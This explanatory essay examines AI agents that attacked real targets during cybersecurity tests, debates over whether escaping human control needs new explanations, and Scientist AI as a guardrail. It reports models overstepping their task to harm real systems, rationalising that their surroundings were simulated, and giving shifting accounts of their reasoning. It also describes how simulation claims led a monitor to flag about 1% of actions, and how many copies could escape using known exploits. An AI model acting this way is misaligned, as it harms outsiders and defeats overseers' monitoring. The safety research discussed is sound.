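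Mythos 5 also had a hypothesis, but treated nearly everything as support for it. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 invalid arguments that models gave for the maintainer being simulated. Mythos 5 often argued that an AI must be running the project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers use such assistants too, and if these files were equally common in real and staged projects, finding one would not change the odds that the project was staged. In another argument, which was circular, Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, that attacking the maintainer was the only route it had found, and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise. All the invalid arguments favoured the maintainer being simulated, whereas honest mistakes would probably have favoured each conclusion some of the time.

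The third explanation is that a model had enough information and went ahead anyway. The institute's replays are the best evidence for this. Telling Mythos 5 in 16 statements that the maintainer was real did not reduce its attacks, as it should have if the model attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated. Adding an explicit instruction reduced attacks from 25 in 25 replays to three. Anthropic found the same pattern at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Stronger evidence of a real target raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful step in about 45% of replays either way.

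But Mythos 5 did change course when Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet. It never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This seems to conflict with the institute's result. The timing may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic's line came immediately before the model's next move, while the institute's statements were in a long summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time after the model had taken three more steps.

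The most likely explanation for Mythos 5's behavior combines the second and third explanations. It had a plan that would finish the task, and it seems to have believed it was in a simulation more because of the plan than because of the evidence. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged possible effects on the real world in about 88% of its answers to Anthropic's questions. Some 180 steps later, it did so in about 15%, although it had found no good evidence of a simulation in between. The institute's researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete a task, but they had little information about the training.

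Anthropic could examine the training and found no single cause, but did find a way to reduce the bias. The company had left out of Mythos 5's training some impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. A version trained with a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The research model also behaved better when it was allowed to abandon a broken exercise without penalty. It quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

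### How far to trust the written reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from what the models wrote while working or when answering questions. In August, the institute's researchers told Axios that they did not yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action" (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Reading more of the agent's reasoning could not settle that, because a model does not write down everything that influences it and may write a justification for what it was going to do anyway.

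Mythos 5's answers were also inconsistent. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. After finding that number awkward to defend, it called the estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less, though it had learned nothing new about the target.

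Anthropic also used a tool that turns Mythos 5's internal activity into sentences. At 234 steps, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and at 44 of these the tool produced a description of something real. This could mean that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. But the tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence.

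The replays are more trustworthy on this point because researchers change one piece of information and observe whether the model acts differently, rather than relying on its account of itself. Written reasoning is still useful for suggesting which piece to change, and the institute's researchers would have struggled to start without it. It is more dangerous when a monitor treats it as true. Anthropic ran a monitoring system based on a Claude model on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the claims about a simulation led it to classify the activity as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

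## Whether escaping human control requires new hypotheses

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. The agents that attacked real companies during cybersecurity tests never reached that point, since every session ended. Some researchers think a system would have to form new explanations of the world, as people do, to escape human control, while others think it could do so with methods that people have already published.

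### Deutsch on explanations and persons

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, accepts Popper's account of science as conjecture and criticism, and adds that a good explanation must be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Persephone spends part of each year in the underworld. That explanation is easy to vary, since another goddess with another reason for leaving would do just as well. The explanation that the earth's axis is tilted is hard to vary, and it also implies that the southern hemisphere has summer while the north has winter.

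Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, lists the main points of a talk that Deutsch gave over Skype to an audience in Cambridge. Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI, that AGI is inevitable but shows no sign of being imminent, and that AGIs will be people. Writers who follow him have turned these ideas into a case against the fear of losing control. With its unstated step filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

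1. People create explanations that past data do not contain. Darwin did not derive evolution from measurements of beaks, and Einstein did not calculate relativity from examples.
2. Language models only rearrange their training data, and making them larger will not change that.
3. A system needs to create explanations in order to escape human control, so present AI is no threat of this kind.
4. A machine that could create explanations would be a person, and trying to shackle its thinking would be slavery.

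The claim that language models don't create new explanations depends on how original an explanation has to be. By a modest standard, the claim is false, since Claude suggested the chain of theta lifts for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By a demanding standard, such as a theory that changes how a science describes its subject, it still holds. A commenter in one online debate defended that version, writing that no language model had yet created an explanatory theory. But it is hard to see why an escape would take that much originality. A burglar has to guess how the alarm works, which doesn't require a new law of physics. The argument succeeds only if it applies the demanding standard to models and the modest one to escape.

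Deutsch's followers also say that programmers cannot build a creative machine until they understand how people create explanations. A critic in the same debate replied that engineers have built machines that produce language and handle objects, even though nobody understands how people do either. This seems right, since the network that learned addition modulo 113 used trigonometry that nobody had programmed into it.

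The followers also draw on Popper, who held that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because predicting it would amount to making it. They conclude that forecasts of an AI catastrophe are prophecy. The critic pointed to superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and a defender answered that none of them had ever predicted the content of a discovery. Both are correct, but Popper's point can't support confidence in either direction because, as the critic noted, nobody can be sure that a future machine will be harmless if nobody can foresee what it will think of.

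Some followers expect a machine smarter than people to be more moral too, because moral progress has depended on better explanations. They add that confining such a machine would be the surest way to make it an enemy. The critic answered with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Human examples partly support the critic, since a con artist may understand a victim's feelings very well.

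Even if a creative machine were a person, it might still be unsafe, and some limits on it might be justified. Banks don't enslave new employees by withholding the combination to the vault. Deutsch objects to shackling an AGI's thinking, but a developer could restrict which computers it can reach without restricting how it thinks.

### Altman's question about quantum gravity

In a public conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025, Deutsch said what would change his mind, SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports. Physicists have sought a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, for about a century. Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, found one and could explain how it had done so and why it had decided to work on that problem. Windows Central's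 *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman as adding that it might still have "just looked like a language model output".

Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He therefore objects to what language models have done so far, without claiming that they could never do more. He puts the most weight on the model's reasons for choosing the problem, because he thinks human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

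A model's own account of choosing a problem would be poor evidence that it did so, as the cybersecurity incidents suggested. Complete logs of which problems GPT-8 had considered and dropped would be more convincing. It is also doubtful that choosing a problem is part of understanding it. Many doctoral students work on a question their supervisor picked, and some make discoveries.

The choice of what to work on matters far more for control. A model that makes this choice for itself is pursuing aims that nobody gave it, which would worry a safety researcher, even though the same behaviour would persuade Deutsch that he was dealing with a person.

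Altman's condition has not been met. According to *Science*, a news page on AIAIAI.FYI, the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran used about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra to write a paper on quantum gravity that obtains a finite result and reproduces a known correction to black hole entropy. The physicist wrote it with the model's help, and it is far from a complete theory.

### Hinton on models that already understand

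Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind today's neural networks, thinks language models already understand and that this is a reason for alarm. In a talk reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024), he called it nonsense to say that models store text and paste pieces of it together. Old autocomplete programs did work somewhat like that, offering "chips" after "fish and" because the words often occur together. A language model instead turns each word into a set of features. "Lion" and "tiger", for example, share features such as being large and carnivorous. The model lets the features of different words interact and uses the result to predict the features of the next word.

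Hinton says this process is understanding, and that people understand language in much the same way. In 1985 he built a network with about 1,000 weights that learned from 100 examples to predict the next word in a three-word string. He presented it as a theory of how people learn what words mean. He also thinks AI systems are about to surpass human intelligence, and that it is then "not going to be hard for them to get control".

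Hinton's definition of understanding is too broad for this question. The transformer that predicted planetary orbits also worked from features it had learned, yet it did badly on new questions about the same planets. Hinton is more persuasive about mistakes. He cites John Dean, a witness in the Watergate inquiry, who gave false accounts of White House conversations while honestly trying to remember them. People can therefore invent things and still understand, and perhaps models can too.

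The larger gap in the argument is between being more intelligent than people and being in control of them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but paralysed, so they can't act on the world however intelligent they are. Hinton gives a good reason not to feel safe just because a model "only" predicts words, but to conclude that it would take control, he would need further premises about what the model is trying to do and what it has access to.

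### Known methods, speed and many copies

A system might also escape without any ideas of its own. Bengio and colleagues explain how a model that only imitates people could become more capable than any of them. It learns from nearly everyone's writing, so it can have a combination of skills that no individual has. It can search through more plans and carry them out faster. Millions of copies can work together and exchange information much more quickly than people can talk or write. Bengio and colleagues think the ability to copy itself might be enough on its own to take such a system past human abilities.

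Running many copies of a model can make up for a lack of originality, because the copies can try a known method many more times. Suppose a published attack works on one computer in 10,000 because nearly all owners have installed the fix. A person who tries ten computers a day will need almost three years, on average, to get into one. Ten thousand copies of a model that each try ten a day will get into about ten every day.

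Software that understood nothing has done something similar. In May 2017, a program called WannaCry followed fixed instructions to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier. But a security researcher largely halted it within hours by registering a web address, because the program was written to stop if that address existed. WannaCry couldn't detect that it had stopped spreading, form a hypothesis about why, and try something else.

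Known methods may therefore be enough to start an escape but not to keep it going once people respond. The copies in the example would all fail at once when the remaining owners installed the fix. They might not be much better than a single copy at finding a new method, since copies of one model tend to propose similar ideas. To outlast its opponents, a system needs to work out what they have changed. That takes new hypotheses, but only ordinary ones like the householder's about her drain, and current agents already troubleshoot their own failures in this way.

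An AI system escaping human control would also need electricity, computers and repairs, which people still provide. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system without robots could pay people to do physical work for it, or break into the systems that run essential services. Neither requires a new idea, but the AI would need access to money or networks.

### Safeguards against known attacks

Originality could matter more where people have already blocked the known attacks. Defenders mostly build safeguards against attacks they have seen or can imagine, so an attack nobody has thought of may get past all of them. Cryptography provides a recent example.

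Most cryptography relies on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding the two factors from 3,233 alone takes longer. If the factors have hundreds of digits, no published method for ordinary computers finds them in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, but cryptographers trust such a problem because experts have attacked it for years without success. Its difficulty is therefore a conjecture in Popper's sense, well tested but still open to refutation.

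On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, working independently and testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start, but neither company sees an immediate threat to the public. They informed the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or name the affected algorithms. The example about factoring therefore illustrates only the general principle.

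The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards. These are newer methods, based on different mathematics, that the US standards institute NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are switching their own systems to these standards and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

The announcement is good evidence that a safeguard can look sound for years and then fail, but weaker evidence that a model had a new idea. Anthropic and OpenAI credit researchers who were testing models, but do not explain how the researchers and models divided the work. Without a description of the methods, outsiders can't tell whether a model proposed a new line of attack or applied an old one more persistently than people had.

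An earlier case, from July, is easier to assess. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents two attacks that the company's researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme that cryptographers were considering for post-quantum use. The other targets AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, which scrambles data in repeated rounds, but it works only on a version with fewer rounds than the real one. Neither result affected any system in use.

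The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the two attacks differ greatly in how easily others can check them. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers the secret key. The attack on AES is a subtler gain in speed, and confirming it may take an expert even with a proof in Lean. A model could therefore test its own hypotheses about attacks like the one on HAWK by running code, without a laboratory or human help.

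Defenders also benefit from new attacks if they learn of them first. Green (quoted in Willison, 2026) says there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the craft of breaking codes, because the world is still choosing new standards and can reject weak ones. He makes an exception for the possibility that AI undermines every hard problem cryptographers know of.

None of this was an escape, since people received the December findings, reported them and decided how to respond. To escape by exploiting such a weakness, a model would also need something encrypted within its reach and a reason to attack it. If it had found someone's password in an unprotected file, it could use that instead of breaking the encryption.

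### How Scientist AI would work

If intelligence is dangerous only in combination with other things, developers could try to build an intelligent system without those things. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks like Hinton, proposed such a system, Scientist AI, with his colleagues in their 2025 paper.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish three ingredients of agency. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring one state of the world to another, as a chess program prefers winning. They claim that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way they describe, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI would have no goals and could only estimate probabilities.

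It has two components. The first, the world model, proposes theories about causes and effects that would explain the available observations. Instead of settling on one theory, it gives each a weight by Bayes' theorem:

*P*(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−*L*) × *P*(data | theory)

Here *L* is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so each extra bit halves the theory's starting weight. A theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts 1,024 times less probable and can compensate only by explaining the data better.

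The second component, the inference machine, answers questions. It asks what each theory predicts and averages the predictions according to the weights:

*P*(answer) = sum over all theories of *P*(theory | data) × *P*(answer | theory)

Suppose the householder gives the leaking drain a weight of 0.6 and the leaking supply pipe 0.4. She wants to know whether the damp patch will keep spreading if nobody showers for a fortnight. The chance is 10% if the drain is leaking and 90% if the pipe is, so her estimate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 42%. If she had used only the more probable theory, her estimate would have been 10%. If the patch does keep spreading, the weight of the pipe rises to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86.

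Averaging the predictions of different theories matters most when an answer concerns danger. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will kill people, a system that uses only the other will classify the action as safe. Scientist AI would average the two and estimate the risk at about one half. Nobody can list every possible theory, so neural networks would have to approximate both the weights and the averages. A network could still miss a good theory, as scientists do.

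Bengio and colleagues also want the system to separate what is true from what people write. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the data, the system should record that somebody wrote it. They may have written it because it is true, but also because of their mistakes or motives, so the system estimates the probability that it is true as it would for any other hypothesis. A language model that has only learned to continue text does not separate the two.

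Several further rules are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. It trains on a fixed dataset, gets no reward for anything that happens in the world, and keeps no memory between questions. Users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which prevents self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a prediction about an election that changes how people vote.

The paper describes three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to suggest theories and experiments. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Researchers could ask it whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, and how to build one, without having to trust advice from an agent with its own aims.

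### Progress since 2025

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

So far the main result is theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of the part that estimates probabilities, which they call the Predictor. They group all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and prove that

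*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

They expect *R* to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would take many wrong answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 30 separate underestimates of risk, and independent errors underestimated risk half the time, the chance of all 30 would be about one in a billion (1 in 2³⁰). They expect *C* to stay small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing pushes it towards dangerous ones.

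The inequality is simple, but the argument depends almost entirely on these two expectations, which nobody has yet confirmed for a real system. Errors in a network often share a cause, and then 30 of them are not much less likely than one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that *R* could be larger than they expect if harmful errors line up with directions in which networks vary easily. They propose using miniature tests to check whether the signals that guide training happen to select dangerous Predictors.

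The theorem also doesn't rule out errors caused by ignorance, because it compares the Predictor with the best estimate its data allow, and that estimate may be wrong. A guardrail that had learned everything published about cryptography would have underestimated the danger of an attack based on the unpublished weaknesses. To protect against new strategies, a guardrail has to anticipate them, so Scientist AI would need to be good at forming hypotheses even if it were used only to block dangerous actions.

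Training a system to be honest poses a further problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an answer as honest if it reports what the system considers most probable, and truthful if it matches the facts. Developers can reward truthful answers where they know the facts, but this does not guarantee that the system will report its own beliefs where they don't. Bengio and colleagues respond by requiring the Predictor to use plain-language explanations that people can question, but accept that this solves only part of the problem.

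### Whether testing hypotheses requires acting

A hypothesis remains a guess until someone tests it, and testing usually requires action. The householder, for example, had to keep her whole family out of the shower to test hers. One might therefore object that a system must act in the world to truly understand, and that Scientist AI could only ever make clever guesses.

Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2025 paper that one party can choose a test and another can carry it out. Scientist AI would propose the experiments expected to be most informative, and people would run them and add the results to its data. The usual measure is the expected drop in uncertainty, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the householder starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the leak. A fortnight without showers will leave her with 0.59 bits if the patch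 spreads and 0.36 if it doesn't, or 0.46 on average, so the test should remove about half a bit. Repainting the ceiling wouldn't reduce her uncertainty, since the damp would come back under either theory.

Robin's developers already worked this way, with people running the experiments that Robin proposed. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for biology, in which scientists choose which experiments to pursue and the AI records which hypothesis each result bears on. Each test in biology is slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas in mathematics a system can test its ideas without access to anything outside itself.

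The 2026 paper extends the reply to systems that look things up or run simulations. Ordinary program code, whose rules people can inspect, would run the searches and pass the results to the Predictor as information. The safety argument would no longer apply if the Predictor itself learned from the consequences of its own actions. The code would also supply any agency that creative thought requires, so the paper concedes that finding good hypotheses may take some directed effort.

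Testing therefore requires somebody to act, but the system that forms the hypothesis doesn't need to have goals in the world. A system that ran its own experiments would probably learn faster, though, and companies under competitive pressure may not want to wait for people. The separation between forming and testing hypotheses is also easy to undo. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could keep asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer and report back what happened. Together, the user and the AI would then behave like an agent, even though the AI had not changed.

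Deutsch would presumably deny that a system thinks if people choose all its problems. But the machines that proved theorems and suggested drugs worked on problems people had set, and they still came up with ideas their users lacked. This suggests that a system can generate hypotheses without choosing its own aims, at least to the extent that most research requires.

### What goals, access and opportunity add

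An AI system needs more than understanding to escape human control. A model could understand computer networks, invent an attack and test it on a copy of the target, and people could still switch it off if it had no use for the attack or no connection to the target. Scientist AI would be such a system, but nobody has built one to demonstrate this.

Whether understanding is necessary depends on how long the loss of control has to last. A program with no understanding can spread faster than people can react. To stay out of their control after they have reacted, a system would almost certainly have to understand its situation, guess why its methods had stopped working and test the guess. These hypotheses would have to be new to the system, but it would need one that nobody had ever had only if people had blocked every known route, and few real networks are that secure.

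An AI system can escape human control by pursuing a goal that people assigned it. In the four cases that Anthropic investigated, the models pursued their assigned exercise without regard for the harm. Bengio, however, writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in recent incidents "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified".

In those cases, the models could not have harmed outsiders without the accidental internet connection. Limiting what a model can access seems more reliable than limiting what it knows, since models can infer some facts that developers have deleted from their training data.

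Opportunity means whatever openings exist at the time, such as an unfixed flaw or a night when nobody is watching. Anthropic and OpenAI will need until 2027 to replace the weak cryptography in their own systems, and until then anyone who finds the same weaknesses has an opportunity to exploit them. A fast system can use openings that would close before a person could reach them.

Restricting access helps whether Deutsch or Hinton is right about what models understand, so it is a better safeguard than trusting that a model can't have new ideas. But the restrictions must still work when people make mistakes, and in the cybersecurity tests they didn't.
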